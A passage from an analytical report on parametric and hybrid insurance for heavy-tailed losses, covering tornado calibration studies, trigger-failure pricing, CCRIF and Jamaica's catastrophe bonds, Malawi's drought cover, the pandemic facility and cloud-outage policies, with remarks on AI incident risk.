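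The approximation also requires trigger failures to become rare as s grows. For missed losses, this is a weak condition. Losses above s become rare as s grows, so even a trigger that missed all of them would satisfy it. But φ only matters for losses above s, so the approximation is useful for choosing φ only if trigger failures are rare relative to those losses.

### The simulation

Lopez and Nkameni first tested the method on 5,000 simulated losses. The index W was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Given W, the loss followed a Pareto distribution whose tail index depended on W and lay between 0.2 and 0.7. They set the threshold at the 85th percentile of losses, so the index part applied to the largest 15%. They used a loading of 10%.

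The index payment was an exponential function of W, and calibration determined how steep the curve should be. The payment had to lie between s and the average of losses exceeding s at that value of W. For a Pareto loss, this upper limit is s/(1 − γ), which rises from 1.25 times s at γ = 0.2 to 3.3 times s at γ = 0.7. The $250 million payment in the earlier example would equal the limit if γ were 0.6.

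The approximate criterion and the full one gave almost identical curves, and the calibrated payments clustered around the actual losses. Lopez and Nkameni then treated only some of the losses as known and repeated the calibration, increasing the number of known losses each time. When few losses were known, the two-step method came closer to the full-sample result than calibrating directly on the known losses.

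This was an easy test because the simulated losses are exactly Pareto at each value of W, so the approximation has no error apart from trigger failures. The tail index never exceeds 0.7, so every loss has a finite mean, although losses with infinite means are a main reason for the design. The threshold is also low. It is set at the 85th percentile, which is less than four times the smallest possible loss, and about one loss in seven exceeds it. The simulation shows that the two-step method needs less data when the model is right, but it doesn't test how the contract performs for a one-in-a-thousand loss.

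### Tornado losses in the United States

The test on real data used 4,659 tornadoes from 2016 to 2023, including the costliest of the period, which hit the Dallas suburbs in October 2019 and caused $1.5 billion of damage. Lopez and Nkameni divided each loss by the length and width of the affected area, so Y is damage per unit of area. The index was the tornado's average latitude and longitude. They again set the threshold at the 85th percentile.

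They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses, with a tail index and scale that vary with location. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject it (p = 0.50). Adding location raised the log-likelihood from 7,659 to 7,745, which is a clear statistical improvement but a small one for 4,659 losses. Location leaves most of the variation in damage unexplained.

The published estimates give a tail index of about 0.02 at an average location when put into the printed equation, which is barely a heavy tail. With the signs reversed, they give about 1.4, and only this version comes close to the reported log-likelihood. It also agrees with Lopez and Nkameni's remark that the tail index may exceed 1 in some places. A tail index of 1.4 would make the mean loss per unit of area infinite at a typical location. Lopez and Nkameni check for a heavy tail partly with a plot of the average excess over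 a rising threshold, but Chen and Wang warn that this plot does not work as a check of the fit when the mean is infinite.

Because the mean loss might not exist, Lopez and Nkameni limited the index payment at each location to the median of losses above the threshold s. For a Pareto tail, that median is 2^γ times the threshold, or about 2.6 times with γ = 1.4. At least half of the losses above the threshold therefore equal or exceed the payment. The policyholder bears every dollar of damage beyond that limit, consistent with the linear growth of the shortfall in *Parametric insurance for extreme risks*.

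The estimates varied widely in small samples and stabilized at about half of the data, or some 2,300 losses, around 350 of them above the threshold. Lopez and Nkameni conclude that an insurer could manage without the other half, although the errors were lowest with the full sample. Their conclusion is fair for tornadoes, but 2,300 verified losses is a lot for a model with six parameters and a two-number index, and far more than anyone has for AI incidents.

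### The trigger in the tornado study

Lopez and Nkameni started with the correct answer to whether each loss exceeded s, then added random errors at a chosen rate to imitate an imperfect classifier. They did not build a trigger from the tornadoes' locations. As the error rate went up, the calibration got worse, but the two-step method kept its advantage.

This is a reasonable way to study how trigger errors affect the calibration, but it doesn't show whether an insurer could build a trigger with an acceptable error rate, which is the harder problem for a contract that has to pay within days. Location alone would probably not be enough, because extreme tornadoes occurred in nearly every state. Two tornadoes in the same place also have the same W, so any rule based on W must classify them the same way, even if one destroyed a suburb and the other crossed a field.

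A trigger that is wrong only 5% of the time is still expensive, because almost a quarter of the index payments go to small losses, and each of those payments is at least s.

Other researchers have tested triggers directly. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) describes work by Calvet and colleagues, who compared clustering algorithms by how accurately they classify events for a yes-or-no catastrophe bond trigger. The events were synthetic, but the triggers were rules that could operate without knowledge of the loss. The hybrid contract needs a similar test on tornadoes, with wind speeds or radar data as the index, before anyone can say how often it would pay under the wrong part.

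### Comparison with a capped contract

Lopez and Nkameni then compared the hybrid contract with an indemnity contract of the same price that pays at most m. They set the loading on indemnity payments at 40% in both contracts and tried several lower loadings for the index payments, reasoning that an insurer spends less on handling them. For each threshold s, they calculated the hybrid contract's price, found the cap m that gave the capped contract the same price, and compared the average shares paid.

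At high thresholds, the hybrid contract paid a larger average share than the capped one, and its advantage grew as index payments became cheaper. In those cases, the matching cap m was lower than s.

The hybrid contract's advantage, and the low cap, come from the lower loading on index payments. If the trigger works perfectly, the hybrid contract pays at least as much on every claim as a capped contract with m = s. With equal loadings it would therefore cost at least as much, and m could not be lower than s. A lower m is possible only if the discount on the index payments outweighs their extra size. With loadings of 40% on indemnity payments and 10% on index payments, this happens when the average index payment is less than 1.27 times the threshold. The same discount on a flat payment of s would also lower the matching cap.

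A simplified case shows how much depends on the discount. Suppose losses above $100 million have a tail index of 0.5 and the trigger identifies them without error, but the index does not measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold. The hybrid contract pays a flat $150 million for each loss above $100 million. Both contracts pay smaller losses in full.

| Loading on index payments | Cap that gives the same price | Average share of losses above $100 million paid by the capped contract |
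|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200 million | 92% |
| 30% | $165 million | 88% |
| 20% | $140 million | 83% |
| 10% | $122 million | 78% |

The hybrid contract pays 100% of these losses on average, so by Lopez and Nkameni's measure it wins in every row. But the average reaches 100% only because a policyholder with a $110 million loss also gets $150 million. If no claim can count for more than 100%, the average falls to 85%. The hybrid contract then wins at index loadings of 10% and 20% but loses at 30% and 40%, breaking even at about 24%. A more informative index would improve the hybrid contract's results, and false triggers would worsen them.

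The assumed 40% loading on indemnity payments may be too low. Lopez uses the same figure in a study of cyber insurance, based on the French market for medium-sized companies. Insurers there paid out 45% of premiums in 2020, 36% in 2021 and 100% in 2022, an average of about 60%. That leaves 40% of premiums for profit and expenses, but the loading is a percentage of payouts, so on this evidence it should be 67%. A higher indemnity loading would favor the hybrid contract. However, any such figure is unreliable, because payouts rose from 36% to 100% of premiums in a single year.

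In other models, index payments are worthwhile only if the price difference is much larger. Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen (2025), in *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, considered a household with a $500,000 home and a 2% annual chance of a severe flood. The household dislikes variation in its wealth and can buy either indemnity cover with a deductible or a parametric policy that pays a fixed amount per flood. With a 20% loading on the parametric policy, it prefers indemnity cover until the indemnity loading reaches 129%. If it has to spend the same amount on either policy, the break-even indemnity loading is 157%. Avanzi and colleagues note that real loadings can be even higher, citing a study of US homeowners' policies in which the median expected loss was about 28% of the premium, which implies a loading of roughly 260%.

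They also found that a parametric policy can be the better choice for a household on a tight budget. Such a household can afford indemnity cover only with a very high deductible, while a parametric policy at the same price provides a modest but useful fixed payment. This advantage disappears as the budget grows. The model favours parametric cover by assuming that the trigger never fails. It also caps losses at the value of the house, so it is of little use for studying losses with no practical upper limit.

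These averages don't include the value of the hybrid contract's faster payment. Lopez and Nkameni recognise that a policyholder might accept less money if it came sooner, but leave this for later work. Lopez's cyber model does account for speed, by reducing the value of an indemnity payment to reflect the delay. For a company that could go bankrupt before a claim is settled, faster payment could easily be worth more than the differences in the table.

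### Who bears the rarest losses

Two contracts with the same expected payout can cover very different shares of the rarest losses. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, simulated frost damage in three regions and set the index payments so that the average payment equalled the average insured loss. Only the payments had an upper limit. Policyholders tended to receive more than they had lost in moderately bad years, but they received far less than they had lost in the worst years. For a payment that rose with the severity of the frost, shortfalls began to exceed overpayments at return periods of about 60 to 90 years, depending on the region.

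When the three regions were combined in one portfolio and their frosts were independent, that point came sooner, at 32 years. The small overpayments partly cancelled out across regions, but the large shortfalls did not. An insurer could therefore run such a programme for decades with satisfied customers before its main weakness appeared.

When the regions have their worst frosts together, the insurer owes all the index payments at once. In the model's units, the overpayment expected once in 200 years rose from 49 with independent frosts to 70 with perfectly correlated ones, while the shortfall stayed at about 85. Assa describes the insurer as taking back the extreme losses, although in these figures the gap between shortfall and overpayment narrows from about 36 to 15 and doesn't close. Accumulation risk from a widely used AI model could produce the same pattern.

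### What a missed trigger does to the premium

In the four-case example, the insurer owed the full $400 million after a missed trigger. When losses have an infinite mean, the possibility of a missed trigger affects the price of the whole contract, because the indemnity part has no upper limit if the trigger fails.

The expected cost of the indemnity part is the average of Y over all cases in which T(W) ≤ s. It has two components:

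E[Y; no trigger] = E[Y; Y ≤ s, no trigger] + E[Y; Y > s, no trigger]

The first component cannot exceed s. The second is the cost of missed large losses. Let q(y) be the chance that the trigger misses a loss of size y. For a Pareto-type loss, the second component is then proportional to

∫ y^(−1/γ) q(y) dy, taken from s to infinity

If the trigger misses a constant share of large losses, however small, q(y) is a constant and the integral is infinite whenever γ is 1 or more. Even a trigger that catches 99% of large losses would leave the insurer with an infinite expected cost, so no premium would be enough.

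The premium can be finite if misses become rarer as losses get larger. If q(y) falls in proportion to y^(−δ), the integral is finite when δ is greater than 1 − 1/γ.

| Tail index γ | δ must exceed | When the loss is 100 times larger, misses must be rarer by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

These requirements are not very demanding if the index responds to the size of the loss. The three copulas from the previous section give different results when Kendall's tau is 0.5 and the trigger is set at the 85th percentile of the index. With the Frank copula, the trigger still misses about 42% of losses however large they get, so the premium is infinite once γ reaches 1. With the Gumbel copula, the chance of a miss falls in proportion to the chance of a loss that large, and the premium is finite for any γ below 2. With the survival Clayton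 copula, it is finite for any γ below 3. Chen and Wang cite studies of cyber losses that imply a γ between about 1.4 and 1.7. In that range, the premium would be finite with a Gumbel-type index but infinite with a Frank-type index.

The simulated errors in the tornado study belong to the bad case because they depend only on whether a loss exceeded the threshold. The trigger therefore misses the same share of the most destructive tornadoes as of those just above the threshold. With a tail index of about 1.4, the contract as written would have no finite premium.

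An insurer might not notice this in its data, because the average of any sample is finite. With γ = 1.4, the estimated cost of missed losses would typically grow by a factor of about 2.5 for every tenfold increase in data. An insurer that priced the contract on a few hundred losses would get a premium that looked reasonable but was far too low. The calibration would not reveal the problem either, because a missed loss paid in full counts as a share of 100%, the same as a perfect result.

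The simplest remedy is to cap the indemnity part. With a cap of $250 million, the policyholder would receive $250 million for the missed $400 million loss, the same as with a correct trigger but later. With a cap of $100 million, the policyholder would receive only $100 million. Alternatively, the contract could let the verified loss overrule the trigger. If the adjuster eventually found that the loss was above s, the insurer would pay s × φ(W) as though the trigger had worked. A miss would then delay the payment without reducing it, and the premium would be finite as long as φ had an upper limit.

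Lopez's cyber study avoids the problem by reversing the roles of the index and the indemnity cover. His hybrid contract uses the index only for incidents where it predicts the loss well, and pays verified losses in all other cases. He applied it to 1,000 business interruptions caused by cyber incidents, with the length of the interruption and the success of the back-up plan as the index. Regression trees sorted the incidents into seven groups. At the 40% loading, only the group with the shortest interruptions, where the back-up plan had at least partly worked, met his condition for replacing indemnity with an index payment. The model assumes losses with much lighter tails than Lopez and Nkameni's does. The contract also pays full indemnity for the incidents that are hardest to predict, so after a severe AI incident the policyholder would still have to wait for an adjuster to verify the loss.

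## The record of parametric cover for natural disasters and pandemics

Governments have bought parametric cover against disasters for about two decades, so actual payments can be compared with the simulations. The cover has paid quickly when the index is a physical measurement such as air pressure, but even the covers that worked best paid for only a small part of the damage.

### CCRIF and its 14-day target

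CCRIF, formerly the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, insures governments and utilities in the Caribbean and Central America and aims to pay within 14 days of an event. It opened in 2007 and has 40 members, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *CCRIF* (2026).

After a storm or an earthquake, CCRIF enters measurements of the event into a computer model that calculates the government's loss. The policy pays if this modelled loss exceeds an agreed amount, called the attachment point. Strictly speaking, this is a modelled-loss trigger rather than a parametric one, but it pays just as quickly.

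By July 2026, CCRIF had paid out $483 million, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026). CCRIF counts 82 payouts, which makes the average about $5.9 million. Two payments made up more than half of the $215 million paid for events since June 2024: $70.8 million to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa and $42.4 million to Grenada after Hurricane Beryl.

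Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica on October 28, 2025. CCRIF announced a $70.8 million payment, its largest ever, on October 31, and another $21.1 million for rainfall on November 6. It reports paying both within 14 days. The most recent large case followed a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Panama on October 9, 2026. CCRIF announced a $17.4 million payment six days later, also due within 14 days (Jamaica Observer, *Earthquake triggers US$17.4 million CCRIF payout to Panama*, 2026). The 14-day figures are CCRIF's own, but the announcement dates make them believable.

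CCRIF has dealt with basis risk mainly by adding more indices. Members can buy separate policies for cyclones, rainfall, river floods, earthquakes and fisheries, so a storm with moderate wind but destructive rain can still trigger a payment under the rainfall policy. After Beryl, Jamaica received $16.3 million under its cyclone policy and $10.3 million under its rainfall policy. Grenada and its electricity and water utilities received five payments totaling $55.6 million. CCRIF recently added waves to its fisheries policy at Barbados's request, because waves can do serious damage in a storm that does not trigger the cyclone cover.

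CCRIF also makes small payments for near misses, when the modelled loss is between 50% and 99% of the attachment point. It pays at 10% to 49% if ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, has issued a disaster alert for the event. The payment cannot exceed the policy's net premium. Since 2017, CCRIF has made 26 such payments, totalling just over $3.5 million. This cover is close to the premium refund that Clarke recommended for cautious buyers, and CCRIF has nearly always provided it free. But it depends on the same model as the main policy, so a member still gets nothing if the model badly underestimates the loss.

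### Jamaica's catastrophe bond: Beryl and Melissa

The $150 million catastrophe bond that paid for Hurricane Melissa but not for Hurricane Beryl covered Jamaica's rarest storms. The World Bank issued it in 2024. Its terms divided the country into 19 areas, and according to Insurance Journal, it would pay only if the storm's central air pressure fell below a set level in at least one of them. The smallest possible payment was 30% of the cover, or $45 million.

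Jamaica's catastrophe bond did not pay when Hurricane Beryl passed south of the island in July 2024. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, calculates that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. The government had declared the whole island a disaster area, and the bond drew a lot of criticism. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) questioned the design and pointed out that investors profit when such bonds do not pay. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported similar complaints when investors were earning double-digit returns.

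Meenan disagrees that this was a case of basis risk. The bond was meant for storms with roughly a one in 42 chance of occurring in a given year, but relative to GDP, Beryl was only about the fifth most costly storm for Jamaica in 25 years. The finance ministry had also said that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. And Jamaica could draw on more than enough money from other sources to cover the government's costs, which Meenan puts at between $85 million and $200 million.

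The comparison with earlier storms is the best of these arguments, although it rests on few storms and, as Meenan acknowledges, doesn't account for changes in what was exposed to them. The argument that Jamaica had other sources of money is weaker, because $207 million of that money was a line of credit that Jamaica would have had to repay. But if Meenan is right about Beryl's severity, paying $45 million would have been the mistake. A small change in the storm's track would have raised the payment from zero to $45 million, while the damage would probably have changed much more gradually.

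Hurricane Melissa was a far more severe test. The bond's calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, based its calculation on the storm's pressure and track as reported by the US National Hurricane Center. The World Bank (2025) announced a full payout of $150 million on November 7, which was in addition to the money from CCRIF.

The detailed damage estimate took longer. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) put the total cost at $12.23 billion, including physical damage, lost production and extra spending. About a fifth of that fell on the public sector.

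| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by CCRIF | $26.6 million | $91.9 million |
| Paid by the bond | Nothing | $150 million |
| Estimated total cost | About $200 million | $12.2 billion |
| Share of total cost paid | 13% | 2% |
| Estimated cost to the public sector | $85–200 million | $2.5 billion |
| Share of public cost paid | 13–31% | 10% |

Hurricane Melissa cost about 60 times as much as Hurricane Beryl, but the payout to Jamaica was only about nine times as large. The theory predicts such a gap when payouts are capped and losses are heavy-tailed, but two storms are too few to test it, and the loss estimate for Beryl is rough.

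It may also be fairer to compare the payments with the extra public-sector spending the disaster caused than with its total cost. Elizabeth Emmanuel of CCRIF told a conference in September 2026 that parametric insurance is "not a silver bullet" and is often designed to buy time, the Jamaica Gleaner reports. Bello and colleagues estimate the extra spending at about 101 billion Jamaican dollars, or $630 million, and the payments covered 38% of it. That would be very useful to a treasury that needs cash for shelters and repairs, but nearly all of the reconstruction still has to be financed in some other way.

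### The 2026 bond and its price

Jamaica replaced the bond in May 2026 with a larger one, which the World Bank (2026) increased to $200 million after investor demand exceeded the amount on offer. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the new bond keeps the 19 areas and the pressure thresholds, and pays between 30% and 100% of the cover depending on how low the pressure falls. The annual chance of any payment is 3.86%, and the annual chance of a full payment is 1.08%.

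Meenan puts the chance of some payment under the 2024 bond at 2.34%, so the new bond should pay more often. But the World Bank also changed the company that modelled the risk, so part of the increase could come from the model rather than the terms.

Investors in Jamaica's new bond receive a margin of 6.75% of the cover per year, while the expected payout is 2.48%. For $200 million of cover, the margin is $13.5 million and the expected payout is about $5 million. The loading is therefore roughly 170%, far above the loadings that Lopez and Nkameni assumed. Index payments are surely cheap to handle in Jamaica's case too, but most of the loading must pay investors for the risk of losing their principal, which a simpler trigger does not remove.

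This weakens the hybrid contract's price advantage, which came from the ratio between the two loadings. With loadings of 40% and 10%, the average index payment had to stay below 1.27 times the threshold. If investors want another 150 percentage points on both loadings for bearing catastrophe risk, the limit falls to 1.12 times the threshold. The saving on claims handling remains but is small next to the cost of capital.

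### Malawi in 2016: the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, offers drought cover to governments through an insurance company. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite data to estimate whether crops had enough water, and then estimates how many people any shortage will affect. The policy pays if that number is high enough.

Malawi bought this cover for the 2015/16 growing season and paid a premium of $5 million, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. The drought left 6.7 million people short of food, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. But the model calculated that few people were affected, so the policy did not pay.

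African Risk Capacity (ARC) investigated and found that the model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while farmers had increasingly switched to a variety that takes 90 days. The faster-growing variety needs rain at different times, and that year's rainfall pattern was particularly bad for it. Once ARC corrected the growing period, the model represented the drought reasonably well, and Malawi received a payout under a revised policy.

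ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process, and argued that the insurance had not delivered the timely help it promised. VOA reported that ARC's insurance company rejected the findings and said it had worked closely with experts in Malawi to adapt the model. They could both be right, because local experts had helped to set up the model, but it was still based on a crop that most farmers no longer grew.

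This failure came from a change in the relationship between the rainfall index and the loss, not from the index itself. In a hybrid contract, the insurer estimates that relationship from past events. More data from the years when farmers grew long-season maize would only have made the insurer more confident in the wrong estimate.

The correction also took away much of the advantage of parametric cover. To find the mistake, someone had to ask what farmers had planted, which is close to the work of a claims adjuster. ARC then chose to revise the policy, whereas investors in a catastrophe bond would have lost money from such a change and could have insisted on the original terms. African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) sets out a plan for better checks on the model and on how ARC adapts it to each country.

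### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, when international money had been hard to raise quickly. The facility would pay the world's poorest countries once an outbreak met certain conditions. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds to finance it and arranged further cover through swaps, which transfer the same risk without a bond.

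To trigger a payout, an outbreak had to meet several conditions at once. COVID-19 easily passed many of the numerical thresholds, but the contract also required the outbreak to be growing, as measured by a formula in the contract. According to Artemis, this was the last condition to be met, on March 31, 2020, three months after the outbreak began in China. A growth condition prevents the facility from paying for an outbreak that is already fading, but it also delays payment until there is enough data to measure growth.

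The calculation agent confirmed on April 16 that a payout was due, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. WSJ's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that bond investors lost $132.5 million of principal and that the remaining $63.3 million came from other parts of the programme. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* reports 64 recipient countries, an average of about $3 million each.

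Disaster-aid specialists criticised the long wait for the payout. The World Bank's ordinary lending moved faster. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) notes that the Bank announced a package of up to $14 billion on March 3 and approved the first emergency projects on April 2, two weeks before the calculation agent's decision. The facility's payout was about 1.4% of that package.

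The Bank replied that the money would arrive early in the outbreak for the countries it was meant to help. When the last trigger condition was met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). That supports the Bank's point as of the trigger date, but by April 24 the count had reached 35,195 and the Bank had not yet divided the money among the countries. The figures also include only reported cases, which stay low in a country that does few tests, however far the disease has spread.

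The facility closed in April 2021.

### Where the days went

A parametric payment can be late because the index takes time to measure, someone has to confirm that the payment is due, or the transfer is slow. The table shows days since Melissa's landfall in Jamaica and, for the pandemic, days since December 31, 2019.

| Cover | Conditions met | Payment confirmed | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRIF cyclone policy, Melissa | By day 3 | Day 3 | By day 14 |
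| CCRIF rainfall policy, Melissa | By day 9 | Day 9 | By day 14 |
| Jamaica's bond, Melissa | About day 0 | Day 9 | Due by day 34 |
| Pandemic facility | Day 91 | Day 107 | Bond money due on day 136, last transfer to countries by day 274 |

The date used for Jamaica's bond is December 1, which Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout* gave as the latest date for payment. About three quarters of the wait until then came after the calculation agent had finished its work.

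Most criticism of the pandemic facility was about its trigger, and 91 days is a long time to wait for an index. But the last of the money may also have taken as long as 167 days after the decision to reach the recipient countries, since the World Bank (2020) reports only that it had transferred everything by September 30. A better index would not have shortened the steps that followed the trigger. Even if the outbreak had met every condition on its first day, those steps could have lasted until the start of July.

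The payments for Melissa were faster than the full loss assessment by Bello and colleagues, dated February 2026, but not all of them were faster than a rough estimate. The World Bank (2025) published a rapid estimate of $8.8 billion in physical damage on November 19, 22 days after landfall and 12 days before the bond money was due. That was about 16% more than the equivalent of $7.6 billion that Bello and colleagues later estimated, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same assets. A bond that paid based on a rapid damage estimate might therefore have been just as quick, with less basis risk, provided that investors trusted whoever made the estimate.

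CCRIF and the bond paid the Jamaican government, which then had to spend the money, so none of these dates shows when it reached the people who had suffered the loss. Evans (2026), in *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration*, reports that the bond money helped to restore power, and Emmanuel mentions that market stalls, run largely by women, reopened with CCRIF money. Both are sensible uses, but a household without a roof may have waited much longer than 14 days for help.

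Parametric insurance can pay people directly. After a magnitude 6.6 earthquake in Papua New Guinea in December 2025, a scheme run through a women's bank sent money digitally to its insured customers within 14 days. According to UNDP's *PNG’s first ever parametric insurance payments made following an earthquake* (2026), about 3,200 people received a total of 18,400 kina, an average of less than 6 kina each, or between one and two US dollars. The scheme was able to get money to people it had already enrolled, but the sums were too small to make much difference.

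### Evidence beyond individual disasters

The well-known cases don't give a reliable estimate of how often parametric cover fails, because the Beryl and Malawi cases became known through complaints and the successful payments through insurers' announcements. CCRIF's list of 82 payouts leaves out every damaging event for which it paid nothing. To measure basis risk properly, researchers would have to start from a list of damaging events, find the government's loss in each, and then look up the payment.

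The FCDO, the British foreign ministry, published the closest thing to a systematic study, an evaluation of ARC with case studies of three countries. The evaluation found significant reliability problems with the model and linked them to the short time countries had to adapt it before signing a policy. Officials and others in Malawi and Kenya distrusted the model, and some questioned whether satellite data and the crop-water index could measure a drought's effects well enough. The model improved a lot in all three countries over two to three years of adjustment.

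That improvement is encouraging, but it required repeated growing seasons and people who could compare the model's results with what happened in the fields. An insurer of rare catastrophes has far fewer chances to correct its model.

GFDRR (2017), the World Bank's disaster-risk programme, used a method that does not need a long record of payouts. It varied the inputs of ARC's model and measured how much the output changed for maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and rangeland in Mauritania. The results are preliminary and give only orders of magnitude, but the method could be useful for a new risk because an insurer can run it before any disaster occurs. In Malawi, it might have exposed the problem before the government paid its premium, if someone had thought to vary the length of the growing season.

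### What the fast payments depended on

A parametric contract needs independent measurement, but that does not guarantee quick payment. AIR Worldwide was the calculation agent for both Jamaica's bond and the pandemic facility. It confirmed the payment for Hurricane Melissa after nine days and the one for COVID-19 after 107 days.

Melissa was easier to measure because the National Hurricane Center records central pressure, a physical quantity, for every storm, whether or not anyone has bought insurance. Forecasters had the readings while the hurricane was still over the island. Pandemic case counts exist only if patients seek care, laboratories test them and governments report the results. The poorest countries, which the facility was supposed to protect, tend to be least able to do this.

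Modellers also have decades of data on hurricane tracks and pressures, which is why the World Bank could publish a 3.86% annual chance of payment for the new bond and find 25 investors willing to buy it. That figure is an estimate, and a different modeller might have arrived at 3% or 5%. A new kind of pandemic has hardly any comparable history, so the designers of the pandemic cover had to choose thresholds with little evidence of how they would work.

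Finally, the insurer needs an up-to-date model of what the event can damage. This is easiest for buildings and power lines, which change slowly and don't move. Willard (2026), in *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*, reports that governments are still buying more of this kind of cover. The latest payout, which Willard (2026) reported on December 1 in *PCRIC makes $460,000 parametric payout to Cook Islands after Cyclone Xavier*, came from a Pacific insurer similar to CCRIF.

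For AI incidents, these advantages are so far mostly assumptions. An index based on incident reports would have the same weakness as the pandemic facility's case counts, because it would depend on who looks for incidents and who reports them. The exposure would also be hard to track, because a company can replace the AI model behind its product in a day. Malawi's drought model failed to reflect a change in the maize farmers planted, even though that change took place over several years.

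## Cover already sold for cloud outages, cyberattacks and AI performance

Insurers already sell parametric cover for cloud outages. A company that runs its business on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google loses money when those computers go down, and an outside firm can measure how long the outage lasts without inspecting the company's accounts. Cloud outage cover is a closer precedent for AI than hurricane insurance is, because private companies run both cloud and AI systems and many businesses depend on the same few suppliers.

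### How cloud-outage cover pays

In August 2026 the US insurer AIG launched a policy of this kind, which eligible clients in the United States can add to their ordinary cyber policy (AIG, 2026). The new policy pays when a covered cloud service is down for more than two hours. A formula in the contract converts the downtime and its potential financial impact into a payment, and no deductible applies after the first two hours. The measurements come from Parametrix, a New York company that monitors more than 750 data centres and over 9,000 providers of software and other technology.

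The insurer pays nothing for the first two hours, which are the waiting period. Ordinary cyber policies also cover lost business, but their waiting period is usually 8 to 12 hours, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). A client with only an ordinary policy would therefore bear the whole cost of a six-hour outage.

Parametrix also sells its own policies on behalf of insurers. The version it announced in December 2025 sets a daily limit for lost business in advance, and its waiting period can be as short as four hours (Parametrix, 2025). Suppose a retailer's policy has a four-hour waiting period and pays $10,000 an hour, up to a daily limit of $240,000. After a ten-hour outage, the retailer would receive $60,000 for the last six hours, whether the outage came overnight and cost it $20,000 or came on its busiest day of the year and cost it $300,000.

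These sums are small compared with catastrophic losses, which Trout and colleagues say start at hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy has a maximum limit of $15 million, and Insurtech Insights' *Parametrix Unveils New Cyber Insurance Solution for Digital Interruptions* gives a range of $10 million to $50 million for a Parametrix product for large companies.

AIG's product is also a kind of hybrid, but it reverses the order of Lopez and Nkameni's. It uses an index to pay for the short outages that an ordinary policy leaves out, where errors cost little, and an adjuster to verify larger losses. AIG's clients therefore still wait for an adjuster after the worst events.

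### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, a fault in the largest region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted thousands of companies. The outage was a good test of the index because its length depended on how it was measured. AWS published separate times for each service. The table compares two of those times with Parametrix's estimate of the period of complete unavailability and with the time from Amazon's first report until it declared everything normal.

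| What counts as the outage | Length | Time beyond a 2-hour wait | Time beyond an 8-hour wait | Time beyond a 12-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services completely unavailable | About 2.5 hours | 30 minutes | None | None |
| Errors in DynamoDB, a database service | 2 hours 52 minutes | 52 minutes | None | None |
| Failed launches of new virtual computers | 8 hours 11 minutes | 6 hours 11 minutes | 11 minutes | None |
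| First report to full recovery | 14 hours 50 minutes | 12 hours 50 minutes | 6 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |

With a two-hour waiting period, the insurer would owe about 25 times as much under the last definition as under the first. A policy therefore has to specify the service, region and level of disruption covered, as well as the number of hours. Even then, the measurement may not match a client's experience. A shop that needed only the database could have been running again by breakfast, while one that needed extra computers to handle its traffic had trouble until the afternoon.

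Parametrix paid clients fairly quickly after the AWS outage, by its own account. According to *AWS Outage* (2025), the company told brokers within 24 hours which policies the outage had affected. The brokers then asked clients for a declaration of loss, and Parametrix aimed to complete payment within two weeks of receiving it. A broker quoted in the announcement said that clients had received confirmation and payment within days. The timing is similar to CCRIF's 14 days, but the announcement gives neither the number of claims nor the amount paid.

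A purely parametric contract would not need a declaration of loss. The declaration stops a client from collecting for an outage that did it no harm, and it requires much less from the client than a full claim would. But the client has to know it suffered a loss. That would be harder for a company whose AI system had been giving customers subtly wrong advice than for a shop whose website was down.

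Estimates of the total insured loss were much less precise than the measurements of the outage. Four days after the outage, the risk-modelling company CyberCube put the loss at between $38 million and $581 million, with the top of the range about 15 times the bottom (Musselwhite, 2025, *Parametrix provides rapid claims payments following AWS outage*). The World Bank's rapid estimate for Hurricane Melissa was far more precise, so a rapid damage estimate is a less promising alternative to an index for digital losses than for storm damage.

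The range is wide partly because losses count only if the outage outlasts the policy's waiting period. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* describes ordinary cyber policies as having few other restrictions on cover for supplier outages, because insurers were competing hard for customers. A small change in how long a client was offline could therefore determine whether its insurer owed anything.

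### Who measures the outage

Parametrix designs the formula, measures the outage and, for some policies, also sells the cover. It is independent of both Amazon and the policyholder, so neither can easily change the reading. Unlike a public agency such as the US Geological Survey, Parametrix needs insurers to keep working with it and clients to keep buying. Insurers and clients have opposing interests, which may keep the readings unbiased. But the monitoring system is proprietary, so an outsider would find the readings hard to check.

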